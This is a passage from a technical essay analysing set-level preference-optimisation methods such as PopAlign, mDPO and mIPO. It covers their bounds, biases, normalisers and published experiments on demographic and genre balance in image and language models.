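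A loose bound can still be an acceptable training objective if the policy that maximises it also does well on the exact objective. That condition fails in the earlier A/B example, where mixed pairs are the winners and pairs from the reference model are the losers. The exact loss in its sum form balanced that model at β = 2. There are no denoising steps, so M is 4 and β′ is 8. The balanced policy raises the exact objective from −0.693 to its maximum of −0.179. On the bound, even with the best possible μ, the same policy scores −1.30, which is worse than the untrained model's −0.693. The bound reaches its maximum of −0.591 at a policy that produces B only 13% of the time. That policy scores −0.504 on the exact objective, which is better than the untrained model but well short of the maximum.

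### A classifier for winning and losing outputs

The 13% comes from a formula. Each term of the bound has the form used in logistic regression, where a classifier learns to sort items into two groups. Here it sorts single outputs by whether they came from a winning set or a losing set. The classifier's score for an output is β′ times its log-ratio minus μ.

The best possible score of this kind is the logarithm of how much more common the output is in one group than in the other. Let $p_w(y)$ and $p_l(y)$ be the frequencies of y among winning and losing outputs. If μ can take any value and the policy can be any distribution, the optimum satisfies $\beta'(h(y) - \mu) = \log p_w(y)/p_l(y)$, where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of y, and therefore

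$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta'}.$$

The fraction is a density ratio. For diffusion models, the classifier works on noisy images at single steps, so the formula is a more exact guide to the logic than to the numbers. In the example, the ratio is 5 for B and 5/9 for A. The optimum is an even split when β′ = 1 and gives B a share of 0.25 when β′ = 2. The table compares the bound with the exact loss it came from.

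| β in the exact loss | B's share, exact loss | β′ in the bound | B's share, bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | above 0.999 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 20 | 0.11 |

A value of β that suits the exact loss is therefore useless in the bound. The mismatch is worse with ten outputs per set, where β = 2 becomes β′ = 40 and B's share rises only from 0.10 to 0.105. Developers have to choose β′ by experiment, as Li and colleagues did, and its derivation from β then no longer matters.

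The bound's optimum also doesn't depend on the set size k. It depends only on how often each output appears in winning and losing sets overall, so it is the same whether every winning set is {A, B} or half are {A, A} and half are {B, B}. The exact loss treats these two cases differently, as its results for always-mixed and randomly drawn winning sets showed.

Losing the set structure has one advantage. In the bound, any single B among the losing outputs stops B's share from rising to 1, whereas the exact loss needed the rare losing set {B, B}. A dataset of 100 comparisons contains 200 losing outputs, and the chance that none of them is B is less than one in a billion. The problem returns when the reference model almost never produces a given output. SDXL drew no women in 100 pictures of an engineer, so the estimated ratio for women on that prompt would be infinite. If the policy could treat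 that prompt in isolation, it would keep moving towards drawing only women until the developer stopped training.

Research on single outputs arrived at the same loss from several directions. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, train an image model to tell real images from those of its own reference copy, with β times the log-ratio as the classifier's score. They prove that at β = 1 the optimum is the distribution of real images. For other values, with a suitable weight on the losing samples, it is proportional to

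$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\; p_{\text{data}}^{\,1/\beta}.$$

This is the formula above with the losing outputs taken from the reference model and the weight serving as μ. The policy overshoots when β is below 1, as in the A/B example, where β′ = 0.5 gives B a share of 0.9.

Zheng and colleagues also repeat the training in rounds, each using the latest policy as the new reference. In the A/B example, each round would move the log-odds 1/β′ of the remaining distance to an even split. At β′ = 8, B's share would reach 0.36 after ten rounds, so repetition can make up for a β′ that is too large.

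*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum for language models trained with Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), a method from Jung and colleagues that learns from separate good and bad responses instead of pairs. It also shows that the lowest possible loss, averaged over the two groups, is log 2 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. In the A/B example, this minimum is 0.591 for any value of β′, compared with a loss of 0.693 before training. A loss that levels off near 0.59 is therefore not a sign of failure, since one output gives little information about which kind of set it came from.

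The logistic loss also preserves the size of an output's density ratio, which a preference about proportions requires. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) places BCO in a family with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses unpaired good and bad responses, but the two methods estimate different measures of distance between the good and bad groups. According to Haldar and colleagues, KTO's optimum depends only on whether the density ratio is above or below one. In the A/B example, KTO would put all the probability on B.

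In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) aim for the distribution of preferred outputs itself, without an exponent. They assume that the reference model's outputs are a mixture of preferred and unpreferred ones, and prove that with enough data the method converges to the preferred distribution even if judges don't follow Bradley-Terry. As the preferred share of that mixture approaches zero, their logistic loss becomes the bound with β′ = 1 and μ = 0. For sets, a developer who wants the model to copy the winning population should therefore set β′ to 1 and use the reference model's own outputs as losers.

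Paired training has a similar interpretation. *PIPA* (2025) notes that researchers often describe DPO as estimating the log density ratio of positive to negative responses. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, treat the formula for DPO's optimal odds, which Slocum and colleagues also derive, as a ratio for the policy to match. If each pair consists of one random winning output and one random losing output, the preference odds in that formula equal the first output's density ratio divided by the second's. A paired loss on such data would therefore have the same optimum as the classifier if β equals β′. Kim and colleagues also show that a family of losses shares DPO's optimum, though these losses weight pairs differently and give different results in practice.

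Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimises forward KL divergence, which penalises a model heavily for missing anything the target distribution contains. They consider this a weakness, because a model of limited capacity may spread its probability too widely, and they switch to reverse KL, which favours the target's main mode. For a preference about balance, forward KL seems safer, because a model that draws excellent doctors but only of the more common sort does not satisfy that preference.

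### Learning whatever separates the two populations

The density ratio depends on every feature of an output, including those nobody meant to change. In PopAlign, only the winning images come from prompts that name an identity, but the training data pairs both winning and losing images with the neutral prompt. If the identity prompts tend to produce closer framing, different clothes or plainer backgrounds, those features are more common among the winning images, and the policy learns them along with the change in gender and race.

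For example, suppose the judges expressed no preference about backgrounds, but 20% of the losing images and 40% of the winning images have a plain background, regardless of who is in them. The trained model would use plain backgrounds 40% of the time at β′ = 1 and about 29% of the time at β′ = 2.

Li and colleagues used a face detector and a classifier to check only whether the person in the image matches the prompt. They did not test for changes in style, so the size of the effect in PopAlign is unknown. The exact loss has the same weakness, because a set's score is the sum of its members' scores and a shared style adds to each one.

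Zheng and colleagues show that a model trained with this kind of loss can learn differences that nobody has described. They used real photographs as the winning images and the model's own outputs as the losing ones, with no human judgement about what was wrong with the outputs. Training still brought the model's images closer to real ones. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.96 to 1.26 on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels. They wanted the model to learn every difference between the winning and losing images, whereas set-level training is meant to teach it only one.

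A developer could reduce the leak by generating both sets from identity-specific prompts and varying only the proportions. The losing set might contain nine images from "male engineer" and one from "female engineer", and the winning set five of each. Images from the same prompt would look similar in both sets, so the sets would differ mainly in their proportions.

### The normaliser

In the formula for the optimum, μ can take whatever value is best. In practice, Li and colleagues set μ to a weighted mean of the winners' and losers' average log-ratios in the current batch, with weight α = 0.5 on the winners.

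Jung and colleagues also recommend this midpoint for BCO, where they call it a reward shift. They found that it brings the classifier loss closer to the DPO loss. In their tests with two language models and two preference datasets, the classifier loss did worse than DPO without the shift. Adding the shift improved results in all four combinations, and in two of them the classifier loss then beat DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

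The midpoint only approximates the best μ, but the error is small in the A/B example. At β′ = 1, B's share ends at 0.48 or 0.49 instead of 0.50, depending on whether the gradient also passes through μ. A batch average introduces a second error because it applies one μ to every prompt, while the best μ generally differs between prompts. It differs because it absorbs the constant that makes each prompt's probabilities add up to one. A paired loss avoids this error because the constant cancels.

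A batch average is also noisy when the batch is small. In the smallest useful batch, with one winning and one losing image, μ lies halfway between their log-ratios. The two terms are then equal, and the loss is an ordinary DPO comparison of the two images with β = β′/2. PopAlign's batches were not much larger, at two images per GPU.

The choice of α can determine whether training works at all. Suppose that, after multiplication by β′, the winners' log-ratios average 1 and the losers' average −1. At α = 0.5, μ is 0 on this scale, and a typical winner and loser each get a weight of 0.27. At α = 0.25, μ moves to −0.5, closer to the losers. A typical loser then gets a weight of 0.38 and a typical winner 0.18, so the push away from losing images is about twice as strong as the pull towards winning ones. At α = 0.75, the weights are reversed.

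Li and colleagues tried all three settings on SDXL. They measured bias with a discrepancy score, the distance between the average output of a gender or race classifier and the ideal proportions. They measured quality with HPS, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, and CLIP, which scores how well an image fits its prompt.

| α | Gender discrepancy (lower is better) | Race discrepancy (lower is better) | HPS | CLIP |
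|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | diverged | diverged | −0.5 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.258 | 25.9 | 28.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.170 | 0.222 | 23.7 | 26.4 |

With α = 0.25 the model broke down, which Li and colleagues attribute to the push from the losing samples overpowering the pull from the winning ones. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the bias a little further but lowered image quality, which they attribute to a weaker effective divergence penalty.

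The error formula for diffusion models suggests why a strong push away from losing images is more dangerous than a strong pull toward winning ones. The policy's prediction error on a winning image can't fall below zero, which limits how much the image's log-ratio can rise, but the error on a losing image can grow without limit. Winning and losing images of engineers also share most of their content, so a network that gets much worse at predicting noise in one group will probably get worse in the other.

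A related problem occurs in language models trained with DPO, where the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often both fall during training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) discuss this in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. DPO's loss doesn't prevent it because, like the set-level loss, it stays the same when all log-ratios shift by the same amount.

A single-sample loss with a fixed μ changes when every log-ratio shifts by the same amount. With μ = 0, for instance, the loss rewards the policy for giving winning outputs more probability than the reference model does. If μ is a batch average instead, it falls by 2 when every log-ratio falls by 2, and the loss stays the same. PopAlign's normaliser therefore keeps the bound tighter but doesn't control the overall level of the log-ratios.

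Guo and colleagues trace the problem to a part of the DPO loss that does not depend on the preference labels. They split the loss into a signal for each response, based on how often it beats the others, and a regulariser that keeps the policy near the reference model. Standard DPO estimates the regulariser only from labelled pairs. A regulariser computed over all possible responses would also determine the probabilities of outputs that nobody compared. Their method approximates this by treating all unobserved responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. They developed the method for single responses, but the split does not depend on the classifier form, so a set-level version seems possible.

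### Why the middle hump survived

In the test with three humps, PopAlign kept content that appeared in no preference data, while fine-tuning on the winning samples did not. Li and colleagues used normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered at −7, 0 and 7, so the humps hardly overlap. The model could adjust their weights, positions and widths. The weights come from three adjustable scores, which are 1 for the common identity, 0 for the unrelated content in the middle and −1 for the rare identity. Each hump's weight is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of those powers for all three humps.

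Fine-tuning maximises the probability of the winning samples, and none of them lie in the middle. Weight on the middle hump doesn't raise that probability, so every update shrinks the hump until it has practically disappeared.

The preference loss behaves differently because of the normaliser. The middle hump's score affects the outer two only through the shared sum, which changes both of their log-ratios by the same amount. As long as the gradient also passes through μ, this shift has no effect on the loss. The middle score therefore gets no gradient and stays at 0, while the outer scores move towards each other by equal steps. When they meet at 0, all three humps have equal weight, so the middle hump would grow from 0.24 to 0.33.

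The middle hump survives here because the loss is unaffected by a common shift, but in a language model the same property lets good responses lose probability. The outcomes differ because the toy model has a separate setting for the middle hump that training never changes. An image model uses the same weights for engineers and for trees, so training on one can change the other, and the test can't measure how much.

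Li and colleagues used β = 0.5 in this test. If the winning samples were evenly split and the losing ones came from the starting distribution, β′ = 0.5 would have overshot, giving the rare hump 88% of the outer two humps' combined probability. But if 0.5 is the value before multiplication by 2kT, then β′ is 1 for single outputs without denoising steps, and the formula predicts an even split at that value. They also varied α and saw the same pattern as with SDXL. Training diverged at 0.25, and it removed more of the imbalance at 0.75 than at 0.5.

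## Averaging several samples per step

PopAlign trains on one output at a time, so its loss can't distinguish a mixed set from a uniform one. mDPO keeps several outputs together in each update. Wang and colleagues allow each side of a comparison to be a whole population, for instance all the numbers a fair generator would produce, with a label that applies to the population. Each training step then draws a set of k outputs from each side, averages their log-ratios and applies log σ to the difference:

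$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_k = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_\theta(x,y_{w,i}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_\theta(x,y_{l,i})\right]\right).$$

This is the average form of the set-level loss. It is exact if a judge compared these same 2k outputs. If the label instead describes a larger population, the two averages are only estimates, and their noise makes the loss too high on average.

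### Why a noisy average raises the loss

The function −log σ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over noisy inputs is at least as large as its value at the average input. Suppose the winning and losing populations each have two equally common outputs, with log-ratios 1 and 3 in the winning population and 0 and 1 in the losing one. The population averages are 2 and 0.5, so at β = 1 the true loss is −log σ(1.5) = 0.201.

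With k = 1, each step compares one random winner with one random loser, which is ordinary DPO on randomly paired outputs. The four possible differences are 1, 0, 3 and 2, with losses of 0.313, 0.693, 0.049 and 0.127. The mean loss is 0.295, which is 0.094 too high. With two independent draws per side, the mean loss falls to 0.248 and the excess halves to 0.047.

More generally, if the log-ratios have variance $V_w$ among the winners and $V_l$ among the losers, the excess is never more than

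$$\frac{\beta^2\,(V_w + V_l)}{8k},$$

because the second derivative of −log σ never exceeds 1/4. The excess therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

How much this bias matters depends on β. In their random-number test, Wang and colleagues used β = 0.01. If the variance on each side were 4, the excess would be at most 0.0001 even with k = 1, compared with a starting loss of 0.693. Averaging would remove hardly any bias there, though it can still make the gradient less noisy. For stories they used β = 0.1, and the log-ratio of a story is a sum over hundreds of tokens. If it had a standard deviation of 10 on each side and the two population averages were equal, the excess would be about 0.2 with k = 1 and 0.05 with k = 5.

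### Less bias can mean more overshoot

Reducing the bias doesn't always help, because the loss on whole populations may have no minimum. The earlier model produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If the winning population is an even split of A and B and the losing population is the model's original outputs, the winners' average log-ratio exceeds the losers' by 0.4d, where d is again the log-ratio of B minus that of A. The population loss is then −log σ(0.4βd), which keeps falling as d grows, so training would push the model towards producing only B.

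With a finite k, the losing set sometimes contains more Bs than the winning set, and these comparisons limit how large d gets. As in the earlier case of randomly drawn winning sets, the minimum is at βd = log 9 in the sum form. With averages, it is at $d = (k/\beta)\log 9$.

At β = 1, B's final share is 0.50 when k = 1, 0.90 when k = 2 and 0.9998 when k = 5. The model is balanced only when β equals k. In this example the loss has a minimum only because of the bias, and raising k without also raising β moves the model further past an even split.

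### An unbiased estimate for the squared loss

For mIPO's squared loss, the bias has a simpler form. Write c for the target, 1/(2τ), D for the difference between the two population averages and $\hat D$ for its estimate from k outputs per side. The average of a squared noisy quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat D - c)^2\big] = (D-c)^2 + \frac{V_w + V_l}{k}.$$

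The excess here is a plain variance, and the same outputs supply an estimate of it. Wang and colleagues prove that subtracting this estimate removes the bias completely:

$$\hat{\ell} = (\hat D - c)^2 - \frac{\hat V_w + \hat V_l}{k},$$

where $\hat V_w$ and $\hat V_l$ are the usual sample variances, with k − 1 in the denominator. The correction therefore needs at least two outputs per side. No such simple correction exists for mDPO, because the bias of log σ depends on more than the variance.

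Suppose the winning draws have log-ratios 1 and 3, the losing draws have 0 and 1, and the target is 1. The averages are 2 and 0.5, so $\hat D$ is 1.5 and the uncorrected loss is 0.5² = 0.25. The sample variances are 2 and 0.5, so the correction is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. The corrected estimate is 0.25 − 1.25 = −1.0.

The corrected estimate of a squared distance can be negative, even though the squared distance itself can't. If D exactly equaled its target, the true loss would be zero. The uncorrected estimate is never negative, so any noise would make its average too high. An estimate that averages zero despite noise must sometimes be negative to offset its positive values.

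Pairing each winner with a different loser gives two independent estimates of D − c, and their product is an unbiased estimate of (D − c)². If 1 is paired with 0 and 3 with 1, the estimates are 0 and 1, with product 0. If 1 is paired with 1 and 3 with 0, they are −1 and 2, with product −2. For k = 2, the corrected loss is exactly the mean of these products, which is −1.0 here. It is negative because the second pairing gives one estimate of D below the target c and one above it, so these four draws don't show whether D is above or below the target.

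If the four outputs are the complete sets that a judge compared, though, the loss is exactly 0.25 and the correction is a mistake. If a developer draws three outputs from a stored set of five and the label refers to all five, the correction is too large because the formula overestimates the noise.

The correction also changes which way training pushes. The derivative of the corrected loss for a winning output uses the average of the other winners, leaving out the output itself:

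$$\frac{\partial \hat\ell}{\partial h_{w,i}} = \frac{2}{k}\big(\bar h_{w,-i} - \bar h_l - c\big).$$

The derivative is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 for the winner with log-ratio 1, and 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the winner with log-ratio 3. A training step therefore pushes the lower log-ratio down and the higher one up. The uncorrected loss has a derivative of 0.5 for both, so it would push both down.

These pushes average out correctly when the samples are freshly drawn. A fixed dataset of long texts is riskier because each text may appear in only one set. The model can then lower the corrected loss by driving the log-ratios within a set apart. If the winning log-ratios were 0 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, their average would be the same, but the estimate would drop from −1.0 to −4.0. The loss on such a dataset has no lower limit, even with an added negative log-likelihood term, because that term grows linearly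 with the spread while the correction grows with its square. Random integers are safer because the same numbers recur in different sets.

In the A/B example, the corrected loss is lowest at 0.4d = 1/(2τ) for every k of two or more, so setting τ ≈ 0.57 balances the model. Without the correction, the τ that balances the model would be about 0.18 for k = 1 and 0.40 for k = 5. mIPO therefore removes the dependence on k, but the developer still has to find the right τ.

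They also bound how much the estimate varies from draw to draw. With k outputs on each side, its variance is of the order

$$\frac{V_w+V_l}{k}\left(\frac{V_w+V_l}{k} + (D-c)^2\right).$$

Doubling k roughly halves the variance far from the target, where the squared distance dominates the bracket, and cuts it to about a quarter near the target. In a small simulation with the function x², the unbiased estimator had a lower error than the biased one with few samples, and the two performed similarly with many.

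### Memory and computation

With k = 5, each comparison takes about five times as much computation as in DPO, but memory can be a tighter limit than time. The weight on each output's gradient depends on the two averages, so a direct implementation has to keep the intermediate results for all 2k outputs in memory until it has computed the loss.

*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running the policy twice. The first pass computes all the log-ratios without storing what the backward pass would need, and these give the derivative of the loss with respect to each log-ratio. The second pass treats the derivatives as fixed coefficients and processes the outputs one at a time, adding up the gradients. For mDPO, the coefficients depend on only one number per comparison besides β and k. In the example with log-ratios of 1 and 3 against 0 and 1, that number is σ(−1.5) = 0.182,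 so at β = 1 the update pushes each winner's log-ratio up with weight 0.091 and each loser's down with the same weight.

The resulting gradient is exact for the current weights, and peak memory hardly depends on k, but the method requires an extra forward pass. In Leng and colleagues' main tests, with up to 16 responses per prompt, the direct implementations ran out of GPU memory. The same method works for mIPO, whose derivatives also depend only on the log-ratios.

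### The same problem in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start from a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. As with image models, computing the exact probability of a finished output is impractical, so developers use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), an average over random masking levels and choices of masked tokens that never exceeds the true log-probability. They can only estimate this average from a few maskings, so preference training puts a noisy estimate inside log σ even when it compares just two responses.

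Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *LLaDA 1.5* for LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Their score combines four ELBOs, for the policy and the reference model on the winner and the loser. A difference between lower bounds isn't a bound, but they argue that a well-trained model's ELBO is close enough to the true log-likelihood. They show that the noise in the score controls both the bias and the added variance of the loss. The lemma that defines the bias has the wrong sign, because it uses log σ where the loss has −log σ. As with mDPO, the noisy loss is too high on average.

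They bound the bias by the standard deviation of the score. The curvature argument above for mDPO gives another bound, one eighth of the variance, which is tighter whenever the variance is below 64. They measured a variance of 44.0 with one masking per ELBO, 2.2 with four and 1.0 with eight, so the second bound falls from 5.5 to 0.28 and then 0.13.

Their method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), has three parts:

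- It uses more maskings, eight by default, which multiplies the computation by about eight.
- It draws each masking at a different noise level, since repeated maskings at one level give less new information.
- It uses the same maskings for the policy and the reference model, so that much of the noise cancels in the log-ratio.

Sharing the maskings had by far the largest effect on variance. Without it, the variance at four maskings rose from 2.2 to 2,183.7. Yet accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, and the score on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 13.9 to 15.6. Using one masking instead of eight lowered GSM8K accuracy from 83.3% to 80.1%. Variance in the loss therefore only imperfectly predicts the trained model's quality. Zhu and colleagues suggest that unshared maskings may expose the model to more varied patterns.

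The second part of VRPO has a counterpart in set-level training. If each output in a set needs its own estimate, a developer with a fixed number of passes can use many outputs with one masking each or fewer outputs with several maskings each. Adding outputs reduces both the noise from masking and the noise from which outputs were drawn, whereas adding maskings reduces only the masking noise. One masking per output is therefore better when the label covers a whole population. Image training already shares the noise between the two models, because both predict the noise in the same noisy picture.

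*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same estimates in KTO, an unpaired method that puts the noisy score inside σ itself. The sigmoid curves upwards below zero and downwards above it, so noise can bias the loss in either direction. Suppose noise moves the score up or down by 1 with equal probability. If the true score is 1, the loss 1 − σ averages 0.310 instead of 0.269. If the true score is −1, it averages 0.690 instead of 0.731. The noise therefore makes the loss too high on well-fitted examples and too low on poorly fitted ones.

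Jindal and colleagues bound the size of this bias by a multiple of the noise's standard deviation. They reduce the noise with VRPO's methods and also subtract the batch's average score, much like PopAlign's normaliser. In three settings, subtracting the average raised the trained model's win rate against the original LLaDA by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points. Their best models won 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

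### Random integers

Wang and colleagues first tested their method on requests for a random whole number. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B, Meta's 2024 language model, on about 3,000 pairs of sets. The winning sets came from an even distribution over ranges of 6 to 11 numbers, and the losing sets came from uneven ones. The 100 test prompts could use much wider ranges, anywhere between 0 and 1,000, so the test also measured whether the model could generalize beyond the training ranges.

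The winner for each prompt was the model whose answers had higher entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With k = 5, mIPO beat IPO on 95% of the prompts and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. But the single-output methods, IPO and DPO, already beat the supervised fine-tuning baseline on 98% and 99% of prompts, while mIPO and mDPO each beat it on 99%.

The single-output results are strong because each label reflects the distribution a number came from. A number won because it came from an even distribution, and nobody compared the numbers themselves. Training on labels that truly judged individual samples would have left the imbalance unchanged. Suppose 7 makes up 10% of the winning numbers and 60% of the losing ones. In pairs with exactly one 7, the 7 loses 93% of the time. Single pairs therefore carry a good deal of information about the two populations, and the experiment tests whether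 averaging uses that information better.

The comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the gain comes from averaging. Both versions used the same β or τ, but in the A/B example the same setting has a stronger effect when k is larger. Both also trained for 500 steps at the same batch size, so if the batch size counts comparisons, mDPO processed about 80,000 outputs and DPO about 16,000. Tuning β separately and giving DPO more steps would have made the test fairer.

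The measure also has limits, because it counts a tiny difference in entropy as a full win, and entropy also rises when a model spreads its probability over numbers outside the requested range. In addition, all four methods include a negative log-likelihood term, which by itself pulls the model towards an even distribution because the winning numbers are uniformly distributed. The preference loss therefore can't account for all of the improvement over the baseline.

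### Stories in five genres

An even spread of genres is less clearly the right target for fiction, but a model that answers every story prompt with science fiction seems too narrow. Wang and colleagues took more than 8,000 prompts, such as a request for a story about a zombie that remembers its past. For the winning set, they had Llama 3 8B write one story in each of five genres: fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. For the losing set, they had the older Llama 2 7B write five stories with no genre specified. They then trained Llama 3 8B on these sets.

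GPT-4o assigned each new story a genre and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about its quality. The table gives the KL divergence of the genre distribution from uniform, the quality score, and distinct-2, which measures how varied the word pairs are.

| Method | k | Distance from even genres (lower is better) | Quality (out of 14) | Distinct-2 (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.170 | 10.57 | 0.187 |
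| mDPO | 3 | 0.126 | 10.67 | 0.189 |
| mDPO | 5 | 0.142 | 11.48 | 0.192 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.125 | 10.62 | 0.189 |
| mIPO | 3 | 0.094 | 11.19 | 0.185 |
| mIPO | 5 | 0.050 | 10.81 | 0.209 |

If one genre dominates and the other four are equally common, a distance of 0.170 (using natural logarithms) means the dominant genre makes up about 46% of the stories, and 0.050 means about a third. That would be a substantial change, but the table doesn't show a steady benefit from larger sets. From k = 3 to k = 5, mDPO's genres became less even and mIPO's quality score fell. Plain IPO's genres were also about as even as mDPO's with k = 3.

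A bigger problem is that the winning and losing sets came from different models. The stories differ in vocabulary, structure and overall skill as well as genre, and training reinforces any such difference, so the rise in quality may have little to do with variety. Using Llama 3's own stories without a specified genre as the losing sets would have removed the difference between models. It is also unclear how much of the genre result comes from comparing sets rather than from seeing more stories, because the DPO and IPO runs used one story from each side, while mDPO and mIPO used three or five.

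Single-output pairs can also increase variety if the developer chooses them for it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) selects pairs using a diversity criterion as well as a quality threshold. In story writing with the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the number of unique words by 35.1% when the criterion was the model's own probability for a response, by 15.7% when it was word frequency and by 2% when another language model judged diversity. Quality was higher than the original model's in all three cases. The method differs from mDPO's and the measure is vocabulary rather than genre, so this doesn't replicate mDPO, but a fair test of set averaging in fiction should include a baseline with well-chosen single pairs.

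### When the labels are wrong

Averaging may also help with ordinary preferences about quality if the labels are unreliable. Wang and colleagues had the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B each write five responses to prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They labelled every 70B response as better than every 8B response. The larger model is better on average, but some of those labels are bound to be wrong.

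Comparing the averages of several responses gives the wrong answer less often than comparing single responses. Suppose a random 70B response is better than a random 8B response 60% of the time and quality is roughly normally distributed. The average of three 70B responses then beats the average of three 8B responses about 67% of the time, and with five responses each this rises to about 71%. The rate approaches 100% as the sets grow.

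The results mostly followed this pattern. With GPT-4o as the judge, mDPO's advantage over DPO tended to grow as k increased from 1 to 5. mIPO's advantage over IPO showed the same trend except at k = 5, where it fell. Repeating the process with data from earlier rounds improved the mDPO model further each round. Models trained on these synthetic responses did worse than models trained on the original GPT-4 responses when k was small, but better when k was larger.

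Wang and colleagues then checked whether label noise was the reason. They took 20% of the data and used GPT-4o to judge which set was better, with one, two or three responses per set (k). With these cleaner labels, the advantage of larger sets disappeared, apart from a slight gain at k = 2. With the original labels, two and three responses per set both beat one. Models trained on the original labels did worse than those trained on GPT-4o's labels, but the gap narrowed as k grew. They conclude that single-output comparison is the better choice when labels are free of noise.

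The labels are "clean" only in a narrow sense, because GPT-4o both supplied them and judged the trained models. They may be correct, or they may just match the evaluator's taste. The result still makes sense, because an answer to an everyday instruction can be judged on its own, so a set contains no further preference for the model to learn. In this experiment, averaging just makes the labels more reliable, so the gains on Alpaca aren't evidence that the method can teach balance. The finding also doesn't count against set-level training for balance, since a single output can't show a lack of balance.

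### More samples or a different loss

mDPO differs from DPO in two ways: it uses more outputs per prompt, and it averages them before applying log σ. Leng and colleagues' experiments separate these on newer models. Their Margin loss is mDPO's formula with each log-ratio divided by the length of the response. Their All-Pairs loss uses the same responses but applies log σ to each winner and loser pair and averages afterwards. They prove that All-Pairs has the same expected gradient as DPO on random pairs, with no more noise and usually less. Any further difference between All-Pairs and Margin must come from where the averaging happens.

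The two losses distribute the gradient differently. With β = 1, winning log-ratios of 1 and 3, and losing log-ratios of 0 and 1, Margin pushes each winner up by 0.091. All-Pairs pushes the winner at 1 up by 0.192 and the winner at 3 up by only 0.042, because the winner at 3 is already well ahead of both losers.

The table gives average benchmark scores. The first three models trained on stored responses that a reward model had ranked, with the best and worst forming the two groups. Qwen3 4B trained on its own fresh answers to mathematics problems, and a program marked those answers as right or wrong.

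| Model | DPO on one random pair | Margin (mDPO's formula) | All-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.8 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 48.5 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 56.5 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3 4B (mathematics only) | 45.7 | 47.6 | 46.6 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that training on groups consistently beats training on single pairs, but none of their four group losses beat DPO on the overall average for Gemma 3 4B. The other models did gain from group training, but their results don't favour averaging inside log σ. All-Pairs did better than Margin on both OLMo models and worse on Gemma and Qwen. The gap between DPO and the group losses narrowed when DPO used the best and worst response for each prompt instead of a random pair. Most of the benefit seems to come from using more responses, and it levelled off at about eight per prompt on OLMo 3 7B.

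All the scores in the table come from runs with a negative log-likelihood term on the winning responses. Without it, several of the group losses improved at first and then collapsed, and the log-ratios of the winning responses fell substantially. Wang and colleagues trained their DPO and mDPO story models without this term, so those models may have declined in the same way.

Leng and colleagues built their groups from scores for individual responses. Their benchmarks also grade each answer separately, so a model whose outputs had lost most of their variety could still score well.

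## Tests on image models

Two experiments directly measured the balance of genders and races in generated portraits. Li and colleagues tested PopAlign on SDXL, and Wang and colleagues tested mDPO on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. In both cases, the trained model's portraits were more balanced, but it is harder to tell how much of that change came from comparing sets.

### Building balanced sets for PopAlign

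ChatGPT wrote 300 prompts that name no gender or race, such as "a botanist cataloging plant species in a dense forest". Sampling images from such prompts would rarely give a balanced winning set. For example, if SDXL draws a woman for "doctor" 6% of the time, a set of ten pictures would contain exactly five women about once in 7,000 tries.

Li and colleagues therefore added identity words to the prompt, as in "Asian male engineer", and used the resulting images as the winning set. The words covered two genders and six races (white, Asian, Black, Latino Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern). The losing set came from the unchanged prompt. SDXL produced 100 images for each unchanged prompt and 10 for each prompt with identity words. Li and colleagues then used a face detector and a classifier to check whether the people in the images matched the prompts, and dropped any pair of sets that failed.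 Many images of astronauts failed because a helmet hid the face.

A set won because of how the developers had made it, and no judge compared the sets. Li and colleagues also sketch a procedure in which a person builds the winning set by hand. The person starts with some images from the model, picks one at random, and replaces it with a newly generated image if that makes the set fairer. This could cover attributes that classifiers miss, such as non-binary gender. The winning images could also come from the neutral prompt, which would avoid the differences in style that identity words may introduce. Li and colleagues did not try the procedure because of the cost, and it would be slow for a badly skewed prompt. If 6% of the new images showed women, a person starting from ten male doctors would have to review about 108 new images on average to reach five women.

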